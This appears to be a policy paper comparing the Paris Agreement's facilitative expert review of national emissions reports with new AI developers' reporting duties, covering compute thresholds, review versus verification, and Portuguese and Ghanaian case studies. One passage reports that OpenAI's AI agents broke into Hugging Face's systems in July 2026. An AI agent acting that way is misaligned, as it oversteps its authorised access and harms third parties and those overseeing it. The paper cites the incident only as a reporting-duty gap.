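# Facilitative Expert Review of AI Developers' Self-Reported Data: Lessons from the Paris Transparency Framework

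## Self-reported data, expert review and the AI reporting duties in question

In a facilitative expert review, outside specialists read a report that a country or company has compiled about itself, ask questions about it and recommend improvements, but cannot impose penalties. The best-known example is under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Governments report their own greenhouse-gas emissions every two years, and international teams of experts review the results. Developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models must now submit reports of their own to authorities in the European Union and several US states. Climate officials have about two decades of practice at reading such reports, while AI regulators are just starting.

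### Why governments rely on self-reported data

Self-reported data is information that the party under scrutiny compiles and submits itself, as in an income-tax return. Governments accept such data mostly because only the reporter has the information. A national emissions estimate, for example, draws on fuel statistics, cattle counts and factory records that the country's own agencies collect. The gap between what reporters and outsiders know is wider in AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Outsiders try to estimate from public clues how much computing went into a model, but they often get it wrong. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported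 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

Inspection also takes a lot of work. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, surveyed the experts and officials who review emissions reports under the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. A review inside the country took about 150 working days in total, even though the team only checked a finished report and did not measure any emissions.

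Countries resist inspection to guard their sovereignty, while companies lobby against it and seek to protect their trade secrets. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. The bill that became law a year later, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), was much narrower. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means to safety. This approach has a respectable rationale as well as a political one. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that lawmakers who set detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. On this view, the reports are partly meant to provide evidence for later policy.

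The obvious weakness of self-reported data is that the reporter has an interest in what it shows. A government wants to appear on course to meet its climate target, and a developer wants its model to appear safe. Many errors are honest mistakes, made because rules are ambiguous and staff are busy. So a lot depends on what the authority does after receiving the report.

### Degrees of scrutiny

Authorities can do very little with a report or a great deal. Pulles's account of emissions reporting supplies most of the examples here.

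| Degree of scrutiny | What the examiner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of a filing | Records or publishes the report as it stands | Pollution data under community right-to-know laws, which authorities publish as soon as they arrive |
| Completeness check | Looks for missing parts and wrong formats | The UN climate secretariat's initial check of each national inventory |
| Expert review against rules | Has specialists compare methods and figures with the reporting rules | The UN expert teams that read the inventories after the initial check |
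| Verification against independent evidence | Tests a figure against evidence the reporter does not control | Atmospheric measurements of a gas, set against a country's reported emissions |
| Inspection with penalties | Demands records and punishes false or missing reports | A tax audit |

If a developer reports only a third of the computation it used to train a model, neither receiving the report nor checking it for completeness will reveal the falsehood, because the field has been filled in. Expert reviewers might notice and ask about it if the developer left out a stage of training that the rules say to count, or if the number of chips and weeks of training described elsewhere in the report imply a larger total. But if the developer has understated those figures to match, the report is consistent and reviewers have no discrepancy to notice. Exposing the falsehood then requires outside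 evidence. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest that the firms supplying the computing could confirm how much a developer used without disclosing proprietary details. Penalizing the developer requires an inspector with legal powers.

The most important distinction in the table is between review and verification. Review checks whether a report follows the reporting rules, while verification checks its figures against evidence from other sources. According to Pulles, the UN teams only review reports, and a review "does not verify against other independent measurement methods". A country can therefore pass review with a figure that follows every rule but is still some way from its actual emissions.

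People use "review" and "verification" loosely, which causes confusion in AI policy. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 mandates annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. Whether such an audit counts as review or verification depends on whether the auditor may see the test logs or only the company's summary of its tests. Anthropic has announced that it will embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify its practices and monitor its published metrics. That goes well beyond reading a report, though the evidence stays on Anthropic's systems and the company decides who gets access.

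Expert review can only begin once a developer has filed a report. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident fell outside the state's reporting duty, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from the British research centre GovAI. Pho (2026) also covered the gap for a San Francisco news site in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Better reviewers would not have helped in California, because the state's rules did not require a report for them to review.

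### Facilitative review and its three products

In a facilitative review, experts examine a report, ask questions and advise on improvement, but impose no penalty whatever they find. The term does not describe how thorough the examination is. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a paper by the US climate think tank C2ES, describes the Paris version, which is to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, and non-punitive". Reviewers assess whether a report is consistent with the guidelines and identify where it could improve. They may not make political judgments or say whether a country's climate target is adequate.

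Under the same limits, a reviewer could tell an AI developer that its account of a safety test omits the method, if the rules require developers to report it, but not that the model is too dangerous to release.

In principle, a facilitative review could also verify a developer's figures. An expert could compare a reported number with the chip supplier's records, note any mismatch and take no further action. The climate regime combines mild consequences with a moderately deep check of whether reports follow the rules, but a designer of AI review could choose the depth of the check and the consequences separately.

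What might such a review achieve? There are three candidates, and they are easy to run together.

*Better data* means fewer errors, fewer gaps and clearer methods. It is the easiest to observe, because anyone can compare successive reports.

*Trust among those who read the data* means that readers are willing to act on the figures. C2ES describes the purpose of the Paris system as building mutual trust and confidence between countries. AI developers may come to need something similar. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that companies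 rarely share such data. Such an arrangement would achieve little if the companies did not believe each other's curves. A review could therefore be useful even if it changed none of the numbers, as long as it gave rivals a reason to believe them.

Readers can also trust the data too much, and trust is a gain only to the extent that the data are reliable. Readers who mistake a check that the reporting rules were followed for verification of the data will feel surer of a number that nobody has tested, and will be worse off than if they had stayed suspicious.

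*Changed conduct* means that the reporter behaves differently because experts will read the report. This can range from not cheating to a country cutting its emissions or a developer testing its models more thoroughly. Changed conduct is the most important product of review and the hardest to attribute to it. Emissions in the industrialised countries that report every year were 11 to 17 per cent below their 1990 level in 2008–2012, when expert teams reviewed every inventory, but Pulles attributes the fall in large part to economic change in the former Soviet Union and Central Europe.

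Pulles found that successive reviews barely changed the national totals, but still credited the process with improving documentation, increasing confidence and deterring cheating. The evidence for these benefits is uneven. The documents did grow longer, which at least suggests fuller explanation, but Pulles did not measure deterrence.

### Training computation and why laws count it

Most AI reporting duties start from a figure for training computation, or "compute", which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a very large set of values, called parameters, as the model processes large amounts of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the total operations performed, while a chip's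 speed is measured in FLOP per second.

The simplest estimate multiplies three things:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips than this because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

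The amount of computation used to train a model is useful to legislators mainly because developers can estimate it before training starts, and it gives some indication of what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which models trained with more computation tend to make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Developers can test a model's abilities only once it exists and count its users only after release. The figure is also easy to calculate and hard to game, because a developer that cuts computation to stay under a legal threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Such a threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford training runs large enough to cross it.

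Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should decide which safeguards those models need. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

The imprecision has grown. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general data) accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute in later stages, such as training models to reason and having models generate data for other models. Better methods also produce more capable models from the same number of operations. According to Kaplan, most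 Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule whose only threshold was 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

There is also no standard way to count training compute. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. They also thought the exact method unimportant while totals were growing fourfold a year. That was reasonable in 2024, but the later stages are now so much larger that two honest developers could report quite different totals for the same model. Expert review against rules might fix this kind of problem, but a rule for counting has to be written first.

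The number of staff a review needs depends partly on how many models it covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028.

### The duties, and the question

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The US federal training-run reports of 2024 were based on Executive Order 14110, now defunct. The order told companies to notify the government of models above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. According to AEI's think-tank comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's governor signed the newest, which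 is modelled on the other two, in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

If experts may only ask and advise, what improves in reports like these, and what does not?

The climate regime is the natural place to look for evidence because the same countries have reported on the same years repeatedly, with experts reading each version, so researchers can see what changed. AI reporting has nothing comparable yet. But success with emissions would not prove that the method works for AI. Governments negotiated the climate rules for themselves and review one another as equals, whereas AI developers are competitors that answer to a regulator. Emissions reporters also share detailed, agreed methods. Those methods were weak for forests and land use, where Pulles found that estimates for the same country and year varied widely from one report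 to the next, and that the expert teams accepted them each time. AI developers don't even have an agreed way to count FLOP, so their reporting is at present more like emissions reporting for forests than for power stations.

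## How the Paris Agreement's technical expert review works

Governments adopted the rules for reviewing one another's climate reports in December 2018, as an annex to decision 18/CMA.1. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) organises the reviews. Paragraphs 146 to 188 of the annex, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), cover the technical expert review.

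This section follows Portugal's first biennial transparency report through the review process. Portugal submitted it on 30 December 2024, a day before the deadline. Each country's report must contain a national inventory and an account of progress towards its climate target. The inventory is the country's own estimate, by source and year, of its greenhouse-gas emissions and the carbon its forests and soils take up. Developed countries must also report the money and other help they have given developing countries. Reviewers examine all three parts. Countries should also describe how they are adapting to climate change, but reviewers read that chapter only if the country asks them to, as Portugal did.

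### The four formats

Paragraph 151 provides for four kinds of review. In an in-country review, the expert team travels to the country with the government's consent. In a centralized review, the experts meet in one place and may review several countries at once. In a desk review, they work from their own countries. In a simplified review, the secretariat's staff, rather than an expert team, first check the inventory for gaps and departures from the rules, and the next expert team follows up on what they found.

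Under paragraph 158, a country's first report gets an in-country review, as do at least two reports in every ten years, including the one that shows whether the country met its target. A country can also request an in-country review, and a review team can recommend one for the next report. Other biennial reports get a centralized or desk review. Under paragraph 160, a country should not have a desk review more than once in five years, or for its first report after setting or updating its target.

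Developing countries that need flexibility may choose a centralized review instead of a visit. Ghana did so, and eight experts reviewed its first report in Bonn in December 2025. The least developed countries and small island states, which may decide for themselves what to report, can also go through a centralized review as a group. The first group review took place in Kigali, Rwanda, in May 2026.

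Simplified reviews are quick and cover the years in which a country submits an inventory but owes no biennial report. Under paragraph 163, the secretariat should send its draft within six weeks, the country has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat should publish the result within another four. UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Portugal* (2025) is dated 24 June 2025, nine months before the expert team arrived in Lisbon to examine the previous inventory. By the time of that visit, Portugal had already replaced the figures under review once and was about to replace them again.

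### From first questions to final report

The secretariat and the country must agree on a review week at least 14 weeks ahead, and the secretariat must pick the team at least 10 weeks ahead. The team should send its first questions at least four weeks before the review week, and it can ask for more information until the week ends. The country should make every reasonable effort to answer each request within two weeks. The country may mark an answer as confidential if it gives a reason, and the experts must keep that information secret even after the review ends.

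Nine experts from nine countries reviewed Portugal's report in Lisbon, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* of Portugal (2026). Experts from Slovakia and Egypt led the team, in line with the rule that one lead reviewer must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The team must give the government its draft findings at the end of the review week, well before publication. It then writes a draft report, the country comments on it, and the team completes the final report, which the secretariat must publish. The table compares the time limits with the dates for Portugal and Ghana. The dates for Ghana come from UNFCCC's report of the same title on that country (2026).

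| Step | Time limit | Paragraph | Portugal | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country submits its report | 31 December 2024 | 3 of the decision | 30 December 2024 | 28 December 2024 |
| Review week | At least 14 weeks after the parties agree on the date | 162(a) | 23–27 March 2026 | 8–12 December 2025 |
| Team sends draft report | Two months after the review week | 162(e) | 20 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
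| Country comments | One month, or three for developing countries that need it | 162(f) | 22 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Team completes final report | One month after the comments | 162(g) | 6 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 |

In Portugal's review, the country's comments came two days late, and every other step after the review week was on time. Ghana waited more than six months for a draft that was due in two months. The annex sets no penalty for a late draft.

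Paragraph 162(h) also sets an overall limit of twelve months, but it runs from the start of the review process, and the secretariat may spread reviews over the two years between reports. Portugal's review took 18 months from submission and Ghana's took 20. The newest emissions data in both reports were for 2022. Such delays are tolerable for national emissions, which usually change slowly, but would be far too long for AI developers, who may release several new models in 20 months.

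### What reviewers may not judge

The requirement that review be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" comes from paragraph 148, and paragraph 149 turns it into a list of prohibitions. Review teams may not:

- make political judgments;
- review whether a country's climate target is adequate or appropriate, or question its description of the target or the indicators it has chosen to track it;
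- review whether its domestic climate policies are adequate;
- review whether it gives enough support to other countries;
- question a developing country's decision to use a concession, its capacity to do without one, or its own timetable for improvement.

Ghana's report shows how much the second prohibition excludes. Ghana aims to bring its 2030 emissions 64,000 kilotonnes below "business as usual", a projection of emissions without climate policies. The review team noted that Ghana's policies had achieved a cut of 28,700 kilotonnes in 2022, or 45 per cent of the target, and that its actual emissions had risen steadily since 2000, apart from a dip in the pandemic. Both can be true because Ghana measures its cuts against the projection. If the projection is too high, the target is easier to meet. Reviewers can check whether Ghana explained how it made the projection, but they may not say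 that the projection makes the target too easy.

The experts who lead the review teams meet every year to settle common problems, and in May 2026 they added a similar restriction. Many countries have targets that depend on conditions such as foreign funding, including Ghana, where more than half of the target is conditional. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), teams should not assess whether those conditions were met. The country assesses this itself, and the team asks it to if it has not.

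Reviewers sometimes come close to judging the adequacy of a country's domestic policy, which is outside their remit. The team reviewing Portugal wrote that in sectors such as transport and agriculture "more ambitious and effective action are likely to be needed". That is hard to read as anything other than a comment on adequacy, and it stayed in the final report.

### Recommendations and encouragements

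Every finding is either a recommendation or an encouragement. Under paragraph 162(d), the team makes a recommendation if a country has fallen short of a reporting rule that contains the word "shall", and an encouragement if the rule uses "should" or weaker wording. The reviewers do not penalize a country for ignoring either, although a separate compliance committee looks at recommendations for signs of "significant and persistent inconsistencies".

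Reviewers issue a recommendation when a rule uses "shall" and an encouragement when it uses "should", however serious the problem is. Portugal had lost several long-serving inventory experts and had not managed to replace them. The review team thought the remaining arrangements were too weak to keep the inventory going through staff changes, particularly for energy and transport. The rule on maintaining such arrangements uses "should", so Portugal received an encouragement. The team also found blank cells in the reporting tables and wrong notation keys, the standard codes that explain why a cell has no number. These errors are surely a smaller threat to future inventories than the loss of staff, but they led to a recommendation because the rule on notation keys uses "shall".

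Some cases take more working out, and the secretariat keeps a guide to them, UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026). One concerns the choice of method. Countries can estimate emissions from a source by a simple "tier 1" method, which mostly uses international default values, or by higher-tier methods that need more national data. They should use a higher tier for their most important sources where the guidelines call for it, but may fall back on tier 1 if they lack resources and document the reason. The guidance distinguishes three situations:

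- If the country explained its lack of resources in the inventory document, the team only encourages it to move to a better method.
- If it gave the explanation only when the reviewers asked, the team recommends that it put the explanation in the document, and encourages it to improve the method.
- If it never gave an explanation, the team recommends that it either use an appropriate method or document its reasons.

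Portugal's estimate of nitrous oxide from farm soils fell into the second situation. Portugal told the team that it lacked the data, money and knowledge for a better method, and received one recommendation and one encouragement. It can satisfy the recommendation by adding an explanation to the document, without changing the estimate.

Under the guidance, reviewers should also take the country's word on some points. For instance, countries must focus their reporting on the climate policies with the largest effects. If a country states that the policies it listed meet this requirement, reviewers should accept that unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

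### What the team found in Portugal

The findings are in an addendum that UNFCCC (2026) published with the Portuguese report. Each entry gives the rule, the problem, Portugal's explanation and the finding. Three entries illustrate what this kind of review can and cannot catch.

The most spectacular error was in methane leaks from oil refining and storage. Portugal had explained its method, which multiplies the volume of crude oil by a standard emission factor. The reviewers repeated the multiplication and got a higher figure than the one in the table. They concluded that the oil data, the calculation or both were wrong. Portugal then told them that its refineries handle 11 to 17 million cubic metres of crude a year. With the emission factor in the report, 2.18 × 10^-5 kilotonnes of methane per thousand cubic metres, the calculation runs:

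11,000 × 2.18 × 10^-5 ≈ 0.24 kilotonnes

17,000 × 2.18 × 10^-5 ≈ 0.37 kilotonnes

That is 240 to 370 tonnes of methane a year. The figure in Portugal's table for 2022 was 0.0000002628095 kilotonnes, or about 260 grams. The two differ by a factor of roughly a million, which suggests that somebody mixed up the units. The team recommended that Portugal correct the figures for all years.

The reviewers found this using only the country's own numbers and a published factor. Reviewers could check an AI developer's computation figure in much the same way. The error in Portugal's report was small. Even at the upper end, and counting each tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the missing emissions come to less than 0.02 per cent of what the country emitted in 2022.

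A second finding concerned carbon dioxide from limestone and dolomite in fertilizer. The reviewers asked why reported emissions had risen from about 145 kilotonnes in 2020 to 194 in 2022. Portugal replied that it had not asked its data supplier about the rise at the time. Later, while preparing its 2025 inventory, it had noticed a sharp fall in 2023 and checked with the national statistics office. The check revealed a unit error in every year from 1990 to 2022, which had made the emissions look much larger than they were. The reviewers had questioned figures that were wrong, but Portugal had already found the error and prepared a correction without them. The reviewers still recommended the correction because the report under review contained the old figures. Crediting the review with every correction that follows a recommendation would therefore overstate what reviewers achieve.

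The third finding was that the reported energy from burning waste and similar fuels in power plants was more than 50 per cent higher in 2021 than in the years before and after. Portugal explained that one incinerator had reported a higher energy content for its waste that year. The team recommended that Portugal verify the figure and recalculate the emissions if it turned out to be inconsistent. Reviewers in a facilitative review can do little more than identify a suspicious number and recommend that the country check it.

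Other problems may recur in the next review. Portugal had entered the uncertainty of several estimates as zero, without justification. It told the team that it lacked the capacity to assess uncertainty in every sector, and promised to do so once it had the resources. The team recommended a full assessment but had no resources to offer. The rules do provide some continuity between reviews. Under paragraph 7, a country should report, as far as possible, how it is dealing with earlier findings, and under paragraph 185, the next lead reviewers must give priority to issues from previous reviews.

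### Flexibility for developing countries

Many developing countries have few inventory staff and patchy statistics, so the annex relaxes particular rules for those that need it. Each country decides whether it qualifies. Under paragraph 6, it must name the provision it is relaxing, briefly explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Reviewers check that all three are present and recommend adding any that are missing, but they are not allowed to judge whether the explanation is convincing.

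Most of the concessions reduce what the country has to report. The simplest example is paragraph 58, which is worked through in the February 2026 guidance. The latest year in an inventory must be no more than two years before submission, or three if the country uses the flexibility. The possible findings for a report submitted in 2024 are as follows.

| Latest year in the inventory | Country that does not use flexibility | Country that uses flexibility |
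|---|---|---|
| 2022 (two years before submission) | No finding | No finding |
| 2021 (three years before) | Recommendation | No finding |
| 2020 (four years before) | Recommendation | Recommendation |

A country that uses the flexibility and stops at 2021 has fully complied, and the team should not even encourage it to aim for 2022. If it stops at 2020, it has missed even the relaxed limit. The rule still uses the word "shall", so the finding is a recommendation.

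Other concessions weaken the obligation without changing the task. Countries must normally publish projections of their future emissions, but paragraph 92 only encourages this for a developing country that uses the flexibility. If such a country reports no projections, the team makes an encouragement instead of a recommendation. The team also should not tell a country to fix a point covered by flexibility "in the next submission". Where the obligation is weaker, good practice is to refer to the date the country has set for itself.

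A third group of concessions concerns the review process. Ghana used two of these, the centralized review and the longer period for comments. In May 2026 the lead reviewers agreed that countries do not have to give reasons for using them.

For developing countries, the team also helps identify what assistance would improve the next report. Ghana's needs included better documentation of emissions from waste and more advanced methods for forests and land use. Ghana estimated that it needed $1.42 million in reporting support for 2025 to 2027, and it had received $1.10 million for 2019 to 2021. The reviewers can record such needs, but other governments and funds have to pay for the support.

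### Questions from other governments

A public stage, which the annex calls the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", follows the expert review. It covers a country's progress towards its target and its efforts on climate finance. An online platform opens three months before a meeting of the UN climate bodies, and any government can use it to send the country written questions. The country should answer at least a month before the meeting, or two weeks before if it uses flexibility. It can choose whether to answer questions that arrive in the last two months, and can object that a question is out of scope.

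At the meeting, the country gives a presentation and takes questions from other governments. Registered observers, such as campaign groups, may watch but have no right to ask questions. Within a month, the secretariat publishes a recording and the written questions and answers.

This stage should follow the publication of the expert report, so that governments can draw on it. In Ghana's case it came first. In the written exchange that UNFCCC (2026) published, Britain asked about Ghana's climate finance strategy on 8 April 2026. The slides for Ghana's presentation, Ghana's Environmental Protection Authority's *First Biennial Transparency Report* (2026), are dated June. The experts did not send Ghana even a draft of their report until July. Paragraph 197 allows for this, because a country whose expert report is not ready twelve months after submission goes forward at the next opportunity. But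 other governments had to question Ghana without the experts' published findings.

If a country's report is more than a year late, the secretariat still arranges for the country to take part in the public stage, in consultation with its government (paragraph 198).

### The first round

The first round of reviews began slowly and then sped up. EnviroNews Nigeria put the number at 50 by the end of 2025, with more than 30 others on the schedule for the first half of 2026. A draft decision from the COP31 climate conference, COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), gave the totals as of 19 November 2026:

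| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| First biennial transparency reports submitted | 140 |
| Technical expert reviews | 112 |
| Countries in the public stage | 80 |

These numbers are respectable for a system in which reviewers cannot punish anyone. But it took almost two years after the deadline to collect the 140 reports, and 28 of them were not yet included in the count of reviews six weeks before the second reports were due on 31 December 2026.

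The most favourable assessment so far is *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published in October 2026 by the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability. It calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. One author, Toby Hedger, was a lead reviewer of Ghana's report, so this is partly an insider's verdict. That gives more weight to its finding that the public stage has drawn "far less attention from governments and civil society than envisioned". The stage is still new, since countries first took part in 2025, according to C2ES's *Tracking Progress Under the Paris Agreement*. Still, publishing a review does not guarantee that anyone will use it, and an AI regulator that relied on public attention to put pressure on developers would be taking a risk.

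Participants reported practical difficulties in 2026. Portugal told its reviewers that a malfunction in the official reporting software had kept some of its explanations out of the tables. At their May meeting, the lead reviewers asked developed countries for more money and asked all governments to release their experts from ordinary duties for the whole of a review. Any AI review would face the same staffing problem. The lead reviewers also wanted practical training for new experts, because the existing courses had not fully prepared them for real reviews.

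Another concern was that teams had differed in how they identified countries' needs for assistance and told them apart from ordinary findings, which made the results less useful to donors. The lead reviewers agreed on guidance for this and seven other issues. They could not settle two questions about how to assess progress towards targets, one about the indicators that countries choose and the other about reports that cover more than one target. Governments have until 2028 to carry out their first review of the rules.

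## Whether expert review improved national emissions data

Expert teams have reviewed developed countries' emissions inventories since 2000. Developing countries' inventories had no such review until 2015, when a lighter version called technical analysis began. The Paris reviews are too new to show a trend, so the evidence on whether review improves data comes from these older systems.

A country can improve its emissions inventory by documenting more clearly how it reached its figures, by leaving out fewer sources and years, or by making the figures more accurate. Greater accuracy is by far the hardest of these to establish, because countries estimate most of their emissions from statistics instead of measuring them.

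### Repeated estimates of the same year

Every annual inventory from a developed country goes back to 1990, so each submission re-estimates emissions for earlier years. Pulles used these repeated estimates to look for the effect of review. The submissions of 2010 to 2014 contain five successive estimates of each country's emissions in 2008, with a round of expert review between one submission and the next. If reviewers had been finding large errors, the later estimates should have differed noticeably from the earlier ones, and if countries had been understating their emissions to look better, the corrections should have been mostly upwards.

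Most revisions to the emissions estimate for a main sector, such as energy or agriculture, were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, and about as many were downward as upward. Countries generally put the uncertainty of their national totals at 3 to 8 per cent, and almost every new estimate lay within the uncertainty range of the old one.

The revisions also resembled chance variation in how they added up. When ten independent errors of similar size are summed, they partly cancel, so the relative error of the total is about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) smaller than that of its parts. Pulles found that the sector estimates varied two to three times as much as the national totals, which is roughly what chance would produce. He concluded that the changes were "technically irrelevant", since nobody could prove that a later figure was closer to the real one. This is a disappointing result for a process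 that took about 4,000 working days a year.

For forests and land use, however, Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported their land as a net source of emissions in some submissions and a net absorber in others. Pulles mostly blamed the international guidance, which both national experts and reviewers seemed to interpret differently from year to year.

Small revisions to an emissions estimate cannot prove that it has become more accurate. Suppose a country estimates its emissions at 100 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5 per cent, so the actual figure probably lies between 95 and 105 million. After a review, it revises the estimate to 102 million. The new range, about 97 to 107 million, mostly overlaps the old one. Whether the revision is an improvement depends on the actual emissions, which nobody knows.

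| Actual emissions (million tonnes) | Error of the first estimate (100) | Error of the revised estimate (102) | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 3 | Less accurate |
| 103 | 3 | 1 | More accurate |
| 150 | 50 | 48 | Hardly any difference |

The revised estimate is more accurate than the original if actual emissions exceed 101 million tonnes and less accurate if they are lower. Both possibilities are well within the range the country considers plausible.

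In the last row, the country has used faulty statistics in every submission and missed a third of its emissions. Its estimates still agree with one another, so they would look reliable in an analysis like Pulles's, which measures how far apart a country's estimates are. *Climate Change* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a similar case. In 2009, one developed country's national audit office found that the country's inventory might understate emissions by about a third because the compilers had used questionable statistics. The UN review of that inventory had not identified the problem.

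The same analysis also misses real corrections that are too small to stand out. Correcting Portugal's millionfold error in methane leaks, for example, will improve that estimate but barely change the national total. Reviewers of the 2009 US inventory noticed that it relied on a 1996 handbook for the nitrogen in livestock manure, although dairy cows had since become much more productive. GAO calculated that using the old figures understated total US emissions by about 0.2 per cent. The direction of the error was clear, even though the uncertainty range for the US total was far wider, from 3 per cent below the estimate to 7 per cent above it.

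The study by Pulles supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that review barely changed the national totals of developed countries in those years. Review could still have been useful, for at least two reasons. The first is deterrence, since a government that expects experts to read its inventory may take more care over the first version and leave little to correct. However, the revisions would look just as small if no government had been tempted to cheat and the reviewers had achieved nothing. Second, Pulles left out submissions from before 2007 because the review process was still developing, but reviewers probably had the most to correct in those years.

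### Grades for following the rules

Researchers can also ask whether countries get better at following the reporting rules. Romain Weikmans of the Université libre de Bruxelles maintains the *Climate Transparency Adherence Index*, which converts review teams' grades into scores. Its first edition, in 2021, drew on 123 reviews of the biennial reports that developed countries had owed since 2014, the predecessors of today's biennial transparency reports. The teams had graded the completeness and transparency of each section on a four-step scale, for instance from "not complete" through "partially" and "mostly complete" to "complete". The index turns these grades into fractions between 0 and 1, does the same for punctuality, and combines them:

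section score = 0.4 × completeness + 0.4 × transparency + 0.2 × timeliness

A section that arrives on time and reviewers call "mostly complete" and "mostly transparent" scores 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.73. A country's score is the average of the scores for each section of its report.

The first three rounds of reports showed no clear general improvement. Weikmans and Vihma (2022), in *Transparency in multilateral climate governance*, added the fourth round to the comparison. The average score fell slightly among the wealthier developed countries and stayed about the same among the others, which were mostly former communist economies. New Zealand, Portugal and Denmark had improved steadily and now ranked highest, while Australia and Belgium had fallen in the ranking. Weikmans and Vihma suggested that scores might have levelled off, and questioned the common assumption that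 countries get better at reporting through repeated practice and review.

Developing countries' results were even more mixed. By January 2022, half of them had not submitted any equivalent report. Among the twenty largest emitters, South Korea and Argentina had improved, but the scores of India and Malaysia had fallen sharply. Weikmans's team updated the dataset again in July 2025 and planned to adapt the method to the Paris rules, which may make scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

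These scores are a poor measure of the quality of the data. Portugal was among the leaders, and its next report contained the methane error. The scores are not a very good measure of compliance either, because they depend on how strict the reviewers are. If a team calls a section "partially complete" instead of "mostly complete", the score for that section falls by 0.13. Four of the fifteen experts GAO interviewed worried that teams applied the standards inconsistently, and the European Community reported that some countries had received contradictory recommendations. A lower score for Australia could mean a worse report or a stricter team. Reviewers may also get better at finding faults with experience, so reports could improve for years without the scores changing.

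Developed countries generally did best on the section about their emissions, which is technically demanding. They did worse on progress towards their targets, and worst on the money they had given to developing countries. Weikmans and Vihma suspect that politics explains much of this. Reviewers of AI developers' reports might likewise get thorough answers about engineering but little detail about anything that would embarrass the developers.

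### Countries that had no review

Before 2015, expert teams reviewed developed countries' inventories but nobody reviewed those of developing countries, which in effect created a comparison group. In 2010, GAO compared seven of the largest emitters from each group. The seven developed countries had all submitted inventories up to 2008. For five of the seven developing countries (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Malaysia), the latest inventories ended at 1994, and four of those five left out synthetic gases such as refrigerants. Of the seven developing countries, only Brazil and Mexico had quantified the uncertainty of their estimates, and none had documented its methods adequately.

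This is weaker evidence for review than it first appears, because the two groups also differed in many other ways. Developing countries had no fixed reporting schedule, could use their own formats and did not have to cover as many gases. China's inventory was sixteen years out of date but still met the guidelines that applied to it. Many of these governments also had less money and weaker statistics.

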